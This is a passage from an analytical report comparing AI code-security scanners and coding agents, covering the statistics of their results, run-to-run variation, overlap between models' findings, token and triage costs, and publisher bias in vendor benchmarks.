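Winning 12 of 17 tosses isn't unusual the way winning seven of seven is. The totals are 37 and 44 in every row, so a reader can't run the test from them alone. Li and colleagues describe the overlap between the two agents as substantial but don't tabulate it. If a study publishes whether each tool found each flaw, anyone can run the test.

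Total scores are sometimes enough to judge whether a gap is real. Claude Code found 127 of all 155 Java flaws and Codex found 99. The evidence for Claude Code's lead is weakest if their findings overlapped as little as possible within each weakness type. Even then, Codex alone found at most 24 flaws and Claude Code alone found 52. That gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the lead on Java is hard to attribute to chance. On VulnGym's 31 hardest cases, the best combination found seven advisories and the worst found two. The p-value for that gap can't be lower than 0.06, whatever the overlap, so even the largest gap there could be due to chance.

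All these calculations count each flaw as independent evidence, but an agent may miss several flaws in one project for the same reason, such as failing to recognise a memory function.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of cases:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of flaws per project. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a project are no more alike than results from different projects, and 1 if a tool always finds all of a project's flaws or none. For VulnGym, m is 8. If we assume ρ is 0.2, VulnGym's 184 advisories would provide as much evidence as 77 independent ones, and the intervals would be about 55% wider.

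For each weakness type, Li and colleagues took the C and C++ flaws from only three repositories, so their 50 memory leaks are good evidence about those three projects but weak evidence about C and C++ code in general. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole repositories at random and recalculating recall each time, but this is hardly useful with only three repositories. Adding projects is the better remedy.

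### Running the same scan five times

Language models' answers vary between runs, so part of any gap between tools' scores may be luck. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by scanning ten small JavaScript applications five times with each of six configurations, for 300 runs in total. Five configurations were Claude models in Claude Code, and the sixth was Snyk Code, an analyser made by the researchers' employer.

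Snyk Code also supplied the reference list of 44 findings, so its F1 of 100% shows only that it gave the same output every time. A model's F1 measures how closely its findings match Snyk Code's, and a model that found a real flaw Snyk Code had missed would get a lower F1 for reporting it. The researchers acknowledge this and don't present F1 as a measure of accuracy.

Two cases show the difference. One application has a function called dbQuery that looks as if it sends a request to a database but only writes it to a log. The models wrongly reported SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database request, in all 25 runs, while Snyk Code correctly reported nothing. A finding can therefore appear in every run and still be false. In another application, the code that deletes a to-do item builds a database command directly from the item's number. The models again reported SQL injection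 in all 25 runs and were probably right, but their reports counted as errors because Snyk Code had not reported it.

The repeated runs are more informative than the F1 scores. In the table, an extra report is one that matches nothing on Snyk Code's list.

| Claude model and effort | F1 (standard deviation) | Distinct extra reports | Extra reports seen in only one run | Reference findings matched in all five runs |
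|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 75.4% (0.2) | 5 | 0 | 25 of 25 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 75.2% (0.3) | 6 | 1 | 25 of 26 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 68.8% (2.2) | 36 | 17 | 26 of 35 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 67.4% (0.9) | 60 | 37 | 29 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 64.9% (3.5) | 54 | 25 | 29 of 36 |

When a model matched a reference finding in at least one run, it matched that finding in all five runs 85% of the time. The extra reports were less consistent: 80 of the 161 appeared in only one run, and 22 appeared in all five. A developer who ran the same scan twice would mostly see the same reference findings but many different extra reports.

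Part of this contrast comes from the matching rules. A reference finding counts as matched if the model reports the right type of weakness, regardless of the location it gives. Two extra reports count as the same only if they have the same type, file and line. A model that reported the same problem at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next would add two unstable reports to the total.

The standard deviations help in judging small gaps. Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.5 points higher at medium effort than at high effort, but its high-effort scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs. The uncertainty of an average over five runs is the standard deviation divided by √5, which is 1.6 points at high effort and 0.4 at medium, so the gap could well be chance. More runs would settle which effort level does better on these ten small applications, but not whether the result holds for other code.

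Studies also differ in how they turn several runs into one score. Ubl and Dodds report the median of three runs. *Cyber Model Arena*, a comparison of coding agents by the cloud-security company Wiz, uses the best of three runs on each challenge. Under this rule, an agent with a 40% chance of solving each challenge in a single run would score about 78%, ahead of an agent that solves the same 60% of challenges in every run. Best-of-three scores are comparable only with other best-of-three scores, and they apply to a customer who pays for three runs and can recognise the right answer.

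### When a combination beats the best tool

A ranking is useful to a team that can run only one tool. A team that can run several needs to know what each tool finds that the others miss, which a ranking doesn't show. CodeQL found 16 of the 49 path traversal flaws in the January study, but at most three of those 16 were flaws that no other tool found.

In November 2026, the security company Echo tested how much different models' findings overlap. It had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 scan three widely used open-source projects with the same harness, according to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). The models filed 446 findings. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives, and findings about unreachable code or documented behaviour, 121 distinct issues remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, while 20 were found by two models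 and 100 by a single model.

By these numbers, the average model found 48 of the 121 issues, or 39%. A team that used only one model would have missed most of what the three found together. Models' findings can overlap much more when the flaws are already known. In Yang and colleagues' test of code changes, the best model found 207 of the 265 flaws and all eight together found 242, so combining models added far less.

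The low overlap also suggests that many issues remain undiscovered. Ecologists use Chao's estimator to estimate how many species they haven't seen from the number seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice. Echo's results include 100 issues that only a single model found and 20 that exactly two models found, so the formula gives (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20), or about 167 issues that none of the models found. The estimate is fragile, because it would fall to about 42 if only half of the 100 single-model issues were real.

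It is uncertain how many of these issues are real. Echo ran automated tests on the 55 issues the models rated high or critical, and confirmed 31 at high severity. Severity ratings also differed between models. For one issue in a JavaScript package with more than 350 million monthly downloads, GLM-5.3 rated it critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classed the behaviour as documented and harmless. After testing, Echo rated the issue low.

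Low overlap between models doesn't prove that they have different strengths, because one model's findings can also vary between runs. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) describes a test by the vendor Contrast Security in which three AI scanners had 5% of their findings in common. When Contrast ran one scanner three times on the same code, it reproduced only 17% of its findings. Much of the apparent difference between scanners may therefore be variation between runs. To separate the two, a study should compare three models run once each with one model run three times.

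If results vary mostly between runs of the same model, repeating the cheapest good model may work as well as using three different models. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and PentesterLab (2026) reports that pooling the three runs substantially increased the number of flaws found for most models. Cloudflare recommends changing models instead, because one model tends to examine the code the same way each time. Neither approach helps with flaws that every model overlooks. At Airbnb, all three models consistently missed errors in business rules and attacks that passed through a long series of services.

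Combining runs also adds false alarms, often faster than it adds finds. In a rough calculation from the Snyk data for Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, one pass over the ten applications matched 30 to 35 of the reference findings on average and produced 20 to 27 extra reports. Five passes together matched 36 and produced 60 extra reports. The team would have paid for five scans and checked more than twice as many extra reports for at most six more reference findings.

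A study that reports the combined finds of several runs should therefore count the cost of every run and every report, including runs that found nothing new. *Needles and haystacks* argues that ten runs of an open model can make financial sense if each costs a tenth as much as a run of a leading model. The model bills are then equal, but someone still has to read ten sets of findings. The leading model should also get as many runs as the same total budget allows, after counting the cost of checking its reports.

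In Echo's test, Mythos cost $303, GPT-5.6 Sol $30 and GLM-5.3 $22. Running all three cost $355, only 17% more than Mythos alone, so adding the two cheaper models was a small expense compared with checking the 446 findings from all three. A ranking could list the combination as a separate entry, with its cost and number of findings, alongside the individual models.

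## What did the scan cost, and how should that be reported?

Echo's scans of the same three projects cost between $22 and $303, depending on the model. Most of such a bill is for tokens, and providers charge very different prices for different kinds of token. How cheap a tool looks also depends on which findings researchers count when they calculate the cost per finding, and whose working time they leave out.

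### How a token bill adds up

A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls. Each time a coding agent takes a step, its harness sends the model the whole conversation again, including the instructions, the files opened so far and the earlier replies. To make this cheaper, providers store text that the model has already processed and charge less when the same text comes back. With this storage, called a cache, a bill has four kinds of token:

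- Fresh input is text that the model processes at the normal price.
- Cache writes are input that the provider also stores for later calls.
- Cached input is stored text that a later call reuses.
- Output is the text that the model writes.

Hou and colleagues' table lists the prices they used for Revelio and the coding agents, in dollars per million tokens, as of 7 May 2026.

| Model | Fresh input | Cache writes | Cached input | Output |
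|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $3.75 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |

The Claude prices for cache writes cover five minutes of storage, and an hour costs more. The bill is the sum over all calls to all models:

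cost = fresh input × its price + cache writes × their price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Suppose an agent on Sonnet 4.6 takes 100 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The conversation ends at 200,000 tokens, but the model processes 10.1 million input tokens because the harness resends the whole conversation at each step. Without caching, this input would cost $30.30. With caching, 200,000 tokens are billed as cache writes ($0.75) and 9.9 million as cached input ($2.97), for a total of $3.72, excluding output tokens.

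The most expensive scan in the January study can be used to check the formula. RepoAudit, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read 225.5 million tokens and wrote 38.1 million on a single project. Li and colleagues report a cost of $1,247.66. The formula gives the same amount if all the input was fresh and cost $3 per million tokens, and output cost $15 per million. At these prices, input cost $676 and output cost $571, so output made up 14% of the tokens but 46% of the bill.

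That project also accounted for 80% of what RepoAudit spent on all nine C and C++ projects. RepoAudit spent an average of $172.77 per project, but only $38 on average for the other eight. On at least one project it used no tokens, probably because it found none of the memory functions on its built-in list and so had no starting point for its analysis. Readers can't see either extreme from an average, so a paper should report the cost for each project.

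Li and colleagues report average costs of $5.38 per project for Codex and $9.67 for Claude Code. These averages also match the cost of charging all input at full price, so they don't seem to include any discount for cached input, which can make up most of what an agent reads.

### Why token counts don't compare across models

The June study, which did apply the discount, shows how large it can be.

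| Tool | Tokens per confirmed vulnerability | Cost per confirmed vulnerability | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 19.2 million | $9.10 | $0.47 |
| Claude Code | 18.0 million | $16.20 | $0.90 |
| Codex | 10.6 million | $8.96 | $0.84 |
| Sorcar | 5.0 million | $6.27 | $1.24 |

Claude Code's tokens cost an average of $0.90 per million on models whose uncached input costs $5 per million. The average can be that low only if at least 91% of the tokens were cached input. If 90% of Claude Code's input in the January study had also come from the cache and the rest had been cache writes, it would have cost an average of about $2.50 per project instead of $9.67. RepoAudit probably reuses less text, because it sends many separate questions about different functions. Leaving out the cache discount may therefore make the agents look more expensive relative to RepoAudit than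 they are.

Revelio used the most tokens per vulnerability but cost little more than half as much as Claude Code, because much of its work ran on the cheap Haiku model. In Hou and colleagues' ten-project pilot, Codex also cost less with the model that used more tokens. It used 10.1 million tokens per vulnerability with GPT-5.4 mini, at a cost of $1.86, and 3.2 million with GPT-5.5, at a cost of $3.19. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same source file can have a different token count for each model.

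Token counts are still worth publishing if they are broken down by model and kind of token, so that anyone can recalculate the bill when prices change. A single total doesn't allow this, because a million GPT-5.5 tokens can cost anywhere from $0.50 to $30, depending on the kind.

### Cost per find, and cost per extra find

Hou and colleagues describe Revelio's cost as similar to that of the coding agents. This is true of the cost per confirmed vulnerability, except that Claude Code cost much more. The total bills, calculated by multiplying that cost by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, are very different.

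| Tool | Total bill | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Cost per confirmed vulnerability | Listed flaws found | Cost per listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcar | $194 | 31 | $6.27 | 31 | $6.27 |
| Codex | $349 | 39 | $8.96 | 39 | $8.96 |
| Claude Code | $891 | 55 | $16.20 | 53 | $16.81 |
| Revelio | $1,593 | 175 | $9.10 | 69 | $23.08 |

Revelio spent 1.8 times as much as Claude Code and 4.6 times as much as Codex. It was cheaper than Claude Code per confirmed vulnerability but the most expensive of the four tools per listed flaw. On the ten recent vulnerabilities that the team tested separately, Revelio was the cheapest tool per confirmed vulnerability, at $5.48, and the most expensive per listed flaw, at about $18.90.

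Either divisor is acceptable. Dividing the bill by listed flaws ignores the 106 other vulnerabilities that Revelio found for the same money, while dividing by all confirmed vulnerabilities counts a minor crash as much as a serious flaw. A paper should therefore publish the total bill and both counts, so that readers can work out either figure. These bills are also lower than they would be for a full scan, because each tool searched only one file per project.

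An average doesn't tell a team what it would pay to find more. For that, it needs the extra cost of each extra find:

extra cost per extra find = difference in total cost / difference in finds

| Step up | Extra cost | Per extra confirmed vulnerability | Per extra listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Sorcar to Codex | $155 | $19 | $19 |
| From Codex to Claude Code | $542 | $34 | $39 |
| From Claude Code to Revelio | $702 | $6 | $44 |

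If we count only the listed flaws, each step costs more per additional flaw than the one before, which is common when the easy flaws are found first. If we count all confirmed vulnerabilities, the step to Revelio is the cheapest. A team that looked only at the averages would pay $16.20 per vulnerability for Claude Code without noticing that the last 16 cost $34 each.

The formula assumes the team is replacing one tool with another. A team that is adding a tool should count only the vulnerabilities its existing tools missed. Revelio found 122 vulnerabilities that none of the other three tools found, so adding it to all three would have cost about $13 per new vulnerability.

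### What the same money would have bought

Revelio's budget would have paid for four complete Codex runs on every project, with some money left over. The study doesn't show what Codex would have found in those runs. In their appendix, Hou and colleagues vary how many candidates Revelio pursues and how many attempts it makes on each, but they don't run the four tools at equal budgets.

The ten-project pilot comes closest. The bills below are the cost per vulnerability multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities.

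| Setup | Total bill | Listed flaws found (of 10) | All confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | $16 | 5 | 5 |
| Sorcar, Opus 4.7 | $31 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | $31 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | $57 | 8 | 8 |
| Revelio, 1 candidate per project | $72 | 6 | 6 |
| Revelio, 5 candidates per project | $109 | 9 | 17 |
| Revelio, 10 candidates per project | $211 | 8 | 16 |

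With only one candidate per project, Revelio cost more than Claude Code and found fewer flaws. Its first stage, which lists and ranks possible flaws, cost about $46 in all three versions. Revelio could not confirm any flaws for less than that, while Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 found seven for $31. Revelio had an advantage only when the budget covered several candidates per project, and no one ran Claude Code with a $109 budget to see whether it would catch up.

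In the last row, pursuing the ten highest-ranked candidates found less on both measures than pursuing the top five. The ten should include those five, so pursuing them ought to find at least as much. The drop is most likely noise, caused by the model's answers varying between runs.

A fair test would give every tool the same limits, say $2, $5, $10 and $20 per project, and plot the number of flaws found against the money spent. If an agent stops early, the researchers can restart it with the remaining money and merge the duplicate reports. A cheaper option is to do a single long run and record the time and the total spent so far at each find. This works only for tools that confirm flaws as they go, and the results may not match those of separate limited runs, because a tool told its limit might plan its work differently.

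*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated attempts can change a cost comparison. The study tested eleven models on 250 tasks, each with vulnerabilities inserted into a real open-source project. An agent had to find the vulnerabilities without a description and repair them. Its patch passed only if it blocked the attacks and kept the program working. Every agent made four attempts at each task.

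| Model | Tasks repaired per attempt | Tasks repaired at least once in four attempts | Cost per attempt | Cost of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $7.40 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 | $10.92 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 | $14.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 | $15.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.16 |

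In a single attempt, DeepSeek is clearly behind the other four. Four DeepSeek attempts cost $0.16 in total and repaired more tasks than one Opus 5.5 attempt, which cost $1.85. They also repaired slightly more tasks than four GPT-6 Astra attempts, which cost nearly 100 times as much. A team benefits from repeated attempts only if it can recognise the successful one. The benchmark has a test for this, but a company searching for unknown flaws usually has no such test.

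These bills can't be used as the cost of detection, because they also cover repairs and because an agent that found a flaw but wrote a bad patch got no credit. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, since Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and DeepSeek in OpenCode, an agent that works with models from many providers.

### What agents spend their tokens on

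The harness can affect a scan's cost as much as the model does. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on ten CyberGym tasks. They told the agents where input enters the program and roughly what format it takes, but didn't describe the flaw. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two of those three, Cybench and EnIGMA, come from research on hacking competitions.

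A run counted as a success if it produced an input that crashed the vulnerable version. For recall, the repaired version also had to run normally on that input.

| Agent | Model | Successes (of 10) | Recall (of 10) | Total bill | Cost per success | Cost per flaw counted in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 8 | $8.58 | $0.86 | $1.07 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 | $4.21 |
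| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 3 | $49.34 | $9.87 | $16.45 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 5 | $21.43 | $2.68 | $4.29 |

OpenCode succeeded on every task for about a sixth of what it cost Cybench to succeed on half of them. One possible reason is that Cybench and EnIGMA cut off old messages when a conversation gets long, so they may have to read the same code again. Cutting messages can also reduce the discount for cached input, because a provider normally reuses stored text only if the conversation still begins the same way. Lu and colleagues suggest that truncation contributed to the costs, but they didn't test its effect separately.

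The choice between success and recall also affects the cost comparison. Codex is much cheaper than EnIGMA per success, but the two cost about the same per flaw counted in recall.

Lu and colleagues also tested each agent with four add-ons meant to save money, for a total of 200 runs and 777 million tokens. They classified every step by its purpose. Agents spent 43.1% of the tokens on finding and understanding code and 17.3% on working out whether and how a flaw could occur, or 60.4% in total. The total is more reliable than the split, because an automatic classifier had first put 55.8% in one group and 4.8% in the other, and a review then moved about 3,000 steps between them. In a later check of 200 steps, people agreed with 94% of the labels.

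These shares measure billed tokens, and each step's bill includes the earlier conversation, so the 43.1% figure doesn't mean that agents spent that share of their effort reading new code. In the 67 failed runs, agents struggled with the reasoning more often than with finding and understanding code. A tool that only made reading cheaper would therefore cut a large part of the bill without removing the main reason for failure.

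### Failed runs, helper models and single runs

Some of the add-ons use a second, cheaper model, and its cost can outweigh the savings. Lu and colleagues found that giving Codex a list of possible flaws from Revelio's first stage cut the cost of Codex's own model by 39% but raised the total cost, including preparing the list, by 15%. Across all four agents and add-ons, only 39 of 160 runs with an add-on succeeded for less money than a successful run without one.

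Leaving out failed runs can also reverse a result. AgentDiet, an add-on that shortens the conversation, cut Codex's bill for all ten tasks by 26%, but raised it by 10% on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without the add-on. A team has to pay for failures, so the cost per confirmed vulnerability should count every run, including runs that crashed or timed out and attempts that a model refused before the researchers switched to another model.

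Lu and colleagues ran each combination of agent, add-on and task once. Their later test of the same four add-ons on 20 other tasks showed how unstable the savings were for Codex.

| Add-on to Codex | Change in total bill, first 10 tasks | Change in total bill, other 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiet, which shortens the conversation | −26% | +33% |
| Revelio's list of possible flaws | +15% | −2% |
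| PAgent, which reports how far an input gets in the program | −21% | +41% |
| CodeGraph, which maps how functions call each other | −27% | +26% |

All four changed direction. The two sets of tasks also differed a lot, since Codex without any add-on averaged $2.14 per task in the first set and $6.63 in the second.

On the 20 tasks, Lu and colleagues' own add-on, AVRI, cut the cost by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode without reducing success or recall. AVRI stores what an agent has learned about the code so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. The savings may be real, but they again come from one run per task, and similar savings from the other add-ons disappeared on new tasks. Repeating each run three to five times would show how much of an 18% difference is due to chance.

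### Work and time outside the token bill

Some tools need expensive preparation before the first scan. In the January study, KNighter's average model bill was only $2.36 with GPT-5.4, but it needed 18 example patches to write its rules from. The researchers also went through CodeQL's and Semgrep's rules by hand and chose 48 and 59 of them. Revelio needs a project that compiles and has a test program that can feed it input. A team can spread such work over all the scans that benefit from it:

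cost per scan = set-up cost / number of scans + running cost

If set-up takes 20 hours at $72 an hour, it costs $1,440. That would be most of the cost of a single scan, but it adds only $14.40 to each of 100 scans. A paper should report set-up hours separately because teams run different numbers of scans.

Time matters too, because developers won't wait a day for a scan before merging a small change. These are the averages per project in the January study. The tools covered different projects, so small differences mean little.

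| Tool and model | Average model bill | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | $85.15 | 3 hours 17 minutes |
| LLMDFA, GPT-5.4 | $58.29 | 25 hours |
| INFERROI, GPT-5.4 | $12.99 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | $9.67 | 13 minutes |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | $5.38 | 15 minutes |
| KNighter, GPT-5.4 | $2.36 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | $2.02 | 36 minutes |
| CodeQL | None | 21 minutes |

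A cheaper scan can take longer. Switching RepoAudit from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.4 halved its bill but tripled its running time. Running time also depends on how many calls a tool makes at once and how busy the provider is, so a paper should state the date of the scan and the number of parallel calls. CodeQL has no token bill, but its slowest project still needed a computer for more than six hours.

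A project's size is a poor guide to the cost of scanning it. When Hou and colleagues scanned seven whole projects with Revelio, the average cost was $43. The smallest project, DNSMasq, has 25,000 lines of code and cost $51, while the largest, Poppler, has 911,000 lines and cost $42. A price per line calculated from one of these two projects would be wrong by a factor of more than 40 for the other. The costs of these scans match the full price for input tokens, unlike those in the comparison with the coding agents, so the two sets of costs aren't directly comparable.

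A developer who pays a fixed monthly fee for a coding agent may see no extra charge for a scan, but the scan still uses part of the monthly allowance. If the fee is $200 and a scan uses a quarter of the allowance, a reasonable estimate of its cost is $50. Researchers who use a subscription should also record the tokens used and calculate their cost at list prices, because vendors can change allowances without changing the fee.

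Companies sometimes report costs in units that readers can't compare. In *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the security company Tenable estimates that continuous scanning with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model would cost about $41,700 in tokens per employee per month, and concludes that this would be too expensive. But a cost per employee doesn't show how much code the model would scan or how many flaws it would find, so another company can't use it to plan a budget.

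### The cost of checking the reports

Tenable also counts senior engineers' hours as a cost, and these can be far more expensive than the tokens. Contrast Security, which sells software that monitors running applications, spent $315 on an AI scan that led to 3,560 findings. The codebase had about two million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan*. Contrast estimated the cost of checking the findings, known as triage, as follows:

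3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 an hour = about $128,000

The hourly rate is a yearly cost of $150,000 per engineer divided by an assumed 2,080 working hours. That leaves no time for holidays or meetings, so the real rate would probably be higher.

Half an hour per finding is plausible. Elastic, a software company that pays outsiders to report flaws, says a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. The January study's average was about 25 minutes per report. The table shows how the estimate changes with the time per finding.

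| Time per finding | Cost of checking 3,560 findings | Compared with the $315 scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $4,272 | 14 times |
| 25 minutes | $106,800 | 339 times |
| 30 minutes | $128,160 | 407 times |
| 60 minutes | $256,320 | 814 times |

Checking would cost more than the scan even at one minute per finding, so Contrast's main point doesn't depend on the exact time. The factor of 400 depends both on that time and on someone reading every finding. Few teams would spend 1,780 hours, most of a working year, on the results of one scan. Most would merge duplicates and start with the most serious findings. Checking a tenth of all the findings would cost about $12,800, though the team would miss any real flaws in the rest.

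The estimate also doesn't give a cost per real vulnerability, because that depends on precision. Each real vulnerability would cost about $361 to find and check if 10% of the findings were real, and about $72 if half were. Contrast has a commercial interest in the comparison, since a high triage cost makes its own approach more attractive.

Applying the same $36 per report to the January study changes how the two coding agents compare. Li and colleagues give the cost per report, and the other figures follow from their data on 24 projects.

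| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model bill for all projects | $129 | $232 |
| Reports | 44 | 131 |
| Reports labelled real | 35 | 28 |
| Model cost per report | $2.93 | $1.77 |
| Model cost per real flaw | $3.69 | $8.29 |
| Model and checking cost per real flaw | $49 | $177 |

Claude Code costs less per report than Codex only because it filed three times as many reports. It costs more than twice as much per real flaw, and the difference grows when the work of reading false alarms is included. These figures use the precision estimates described earlier, for which Codex labelled the reports, including its own.

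Proof reduces the work of checking but doesn't remove it. Hou and colleagues divided the $300 bill for Revelio's whole-project scans by the 19 vulnerabilities they reported, which gave a cost of about $16 per vulnerability. Someone also had to check those 19 and decide that 16 null-pointer crashes were ordinary bugs. At $36 for each of the 35 findings, checking would have cost $1,260 and raised the total to about $82 per vulnerability.

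A flat rate probably overstates the work of checking reports from a tool like Revelio, because rerunning an input that crashes the program is quicker than following a written argument through several files. It may understate the work for a tool that produces vague reports. Researchers who already check reports by hand could record how many minutes each one takes and publish the median for each tool.

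## Why do published comparisons name opposite winners?

Li and colleagues found that coding agents beat every specialised detector, but Hou and colleagues found a specialised detector that beat the coding agents. Five companies that sell security scanners have also published comparisons, and each company's own product came first. The losing tools' scores also vary between studies. Claude Code found more than half of the known flaws in the January and June tests, but only 8% in a test by the security company Fluid Attacks.

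### Five wins for the publisher's product

Fluid Attacks sells a scanner called AI SAST (static application security testing, or checking code without running it). *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark* (Moya) describes a test with 200 code snippets. Half contain a publicly known SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, and half are decoys. With the small model gpt-5-mini, AI SAST found 72 of the 100 flaws, while Codex found 9 and Claude Code found 8.

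AI SAST also flagged 66 of the 100 decoys, compared with two for Codex and none for Claude Code. It flagged real flaws only six percentage points more often than safe code, a gap that chance could easily explain. Its F1 was 0.61, the highest in the test, but a tool that flagged all 200 snippets would have scored 0.67. AI SAST separated flaws from decoys better when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, flagging 47 flaws and 30 decoys.

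Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares Semgrep Multimodal with Claude Security, Anthropic's security product, and with two models given a detailed prompt. Semgrep Multimodal uses ordinary program analysis to list a project's endpoints, the places where a web application accepts requests, and then gives them to a model one at a time. The last column below multiplies each detector's cost per true positive by its recall, to compare total spending.

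| Detector | Precision | Recall | Cost per true positive | Total bill, with the first row as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with a prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 | 0.6 |
| Claude Security, Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 | 91 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 | 2.8 |

Semgrep doesn't say how many flaws or repositories the test contains, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

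DeepSource's *Benchmarks* compares eight code-review tools on 165 changes to JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Of these, 82 contain a vulnerability and 83 are repaired versions, though the company describes all 165 as vulnerabilities. Cursor BugBot found the most vulnerabilities, 87.80%, while DeepSource's tool found 73.17%, Codex 65.85% and Claude Code 47.56%. DeepSource ranks the tools by F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and its own tool leads BugBot by 84.5% to 80.5%. On F2, which gives recall more weight, BugBot would have led by 84.7% to 77.3%.

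DeepSource reports 100% precision for its product, but it counts a false positive only when a tool reports the original flaw in the repaired version. It ignores all other mistaken comments, so a tool that posts fifteen comments, only one of them correct, scores the same as a tool that posts just the correct one.

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested 15 scanners on 26 Python applications deliberately made vulnerable for teaching and hacking competitions. The applications contain 676 labelled flaws and 120 decoys. The specialised product Kolega.Dev came first on F3, the main score.

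| Scanner | F1 | F2 | F3 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 52.4 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 38.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 51.7 | 78.5% | 49.8% |
| Semgrep | 18.9 | 18.0 | 17.7 | 20.5% | 17.5% |

Both authors work for Kolega.Dev and disclose this. They chose F3 as the main score, and their product would have come sixth on F1. The choice is still defensible, because Kolega.Dev overtakes Sonnet once a miss counts as about 1.7 false alarms in the F-score, and under F3 a miss counts as nine. By the paper's percentages, Kolega.Dev found about 210 more flaws than Sonnet and raised about 770 more false alarms, or about 3.7 for each extra flaw. If each false alarm costs $42 to check, as assumed earlier, the added checking costs about $154 per extra flaw.

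Pellew and Raza also count every flaw in an application as missed if a model returns no usable output for it. Sonnet failed on three of the 26 applications and Claude Opus 4.6 on seven. If those applications had an average number of flaws, Sonnet found roughly 56% of the flaws in the applications it completed and Opus roughly 62%, both still well behind Kolega.Dev.

*Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST* (Johnson and Durieux, 2026) also ranks its publisher's product first. The product found 192 flaws in eight open-source projects, 2.6 times as many as Claude Opus 4.7 and 3.5 times as many as Codex. The researchers built the list of real flaws mainly by pooling the tools' findings and checking each one by hand. A flaw that only one tool found therefore counts as a miss for every other tool that supports that project. Endor Labs' product had 63 such finds, and the runner-up had 18.

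### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Interest in the result | Code tested | Source of truth | Information given | Matching rule | Main score | Budget | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None of the tools is theirs | C, C++ and Java projects with 265 known flaws | Public benchmarks | Weakness type | Vulnerable point in the code | Recall | No limit | Coding agents |
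| Hou and colleagues | Built the winner | 100 C and C++ projects | CyberGym | Vulnerable file; memory safety | Input that triggers a sanitiser | Confirmed flaws; recall | $194 to $1,593 in total | Revelio |
| Moya | Company sells the winner | 68 versions of 52 codebases | Public CVEs and decoys | Two weakness types | File, function and type | F1 | $359 to $1,218 in total, for the measured runs | AI SAST |
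| Semgrep | Company sells the winner | Open-source repositories | Company's researchers | Description of the target flaws and how to search | Not stated | F1 | $0.62 to $72.55 per true positive | Semgrep Multimodal |
| DeepSource | Company sells the winner | 165 JavaScript and TypeScript changes | Public CVE benchmark | Change containing the vulnerable file | Same flaw, according to a model | F1 | Not stated | DeepSource |
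| Pellew and Raza | Work for the winner's maker | 26 Python teaching applications | Hand labelling | Minimal guidance on weakness types | File, type and within 10 lines | F3 | $8 to $136 per 100,000 lines, for the AI scanners | Kolega.Dev |
| Johnson and Durieux | Company sells the winner | 8 projects in six languages | Tools' own finds and manual review | Not stated | Not stated | Flaws found; F1 | Not stated | Endor Labs AI SAST |

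In six of the seven comparisons, the publishers had built or sold the winning tool. The seventh, by Li and colleagues, was the only one whose publishers had no tool of their own in the test, and the only one the coding agents won.

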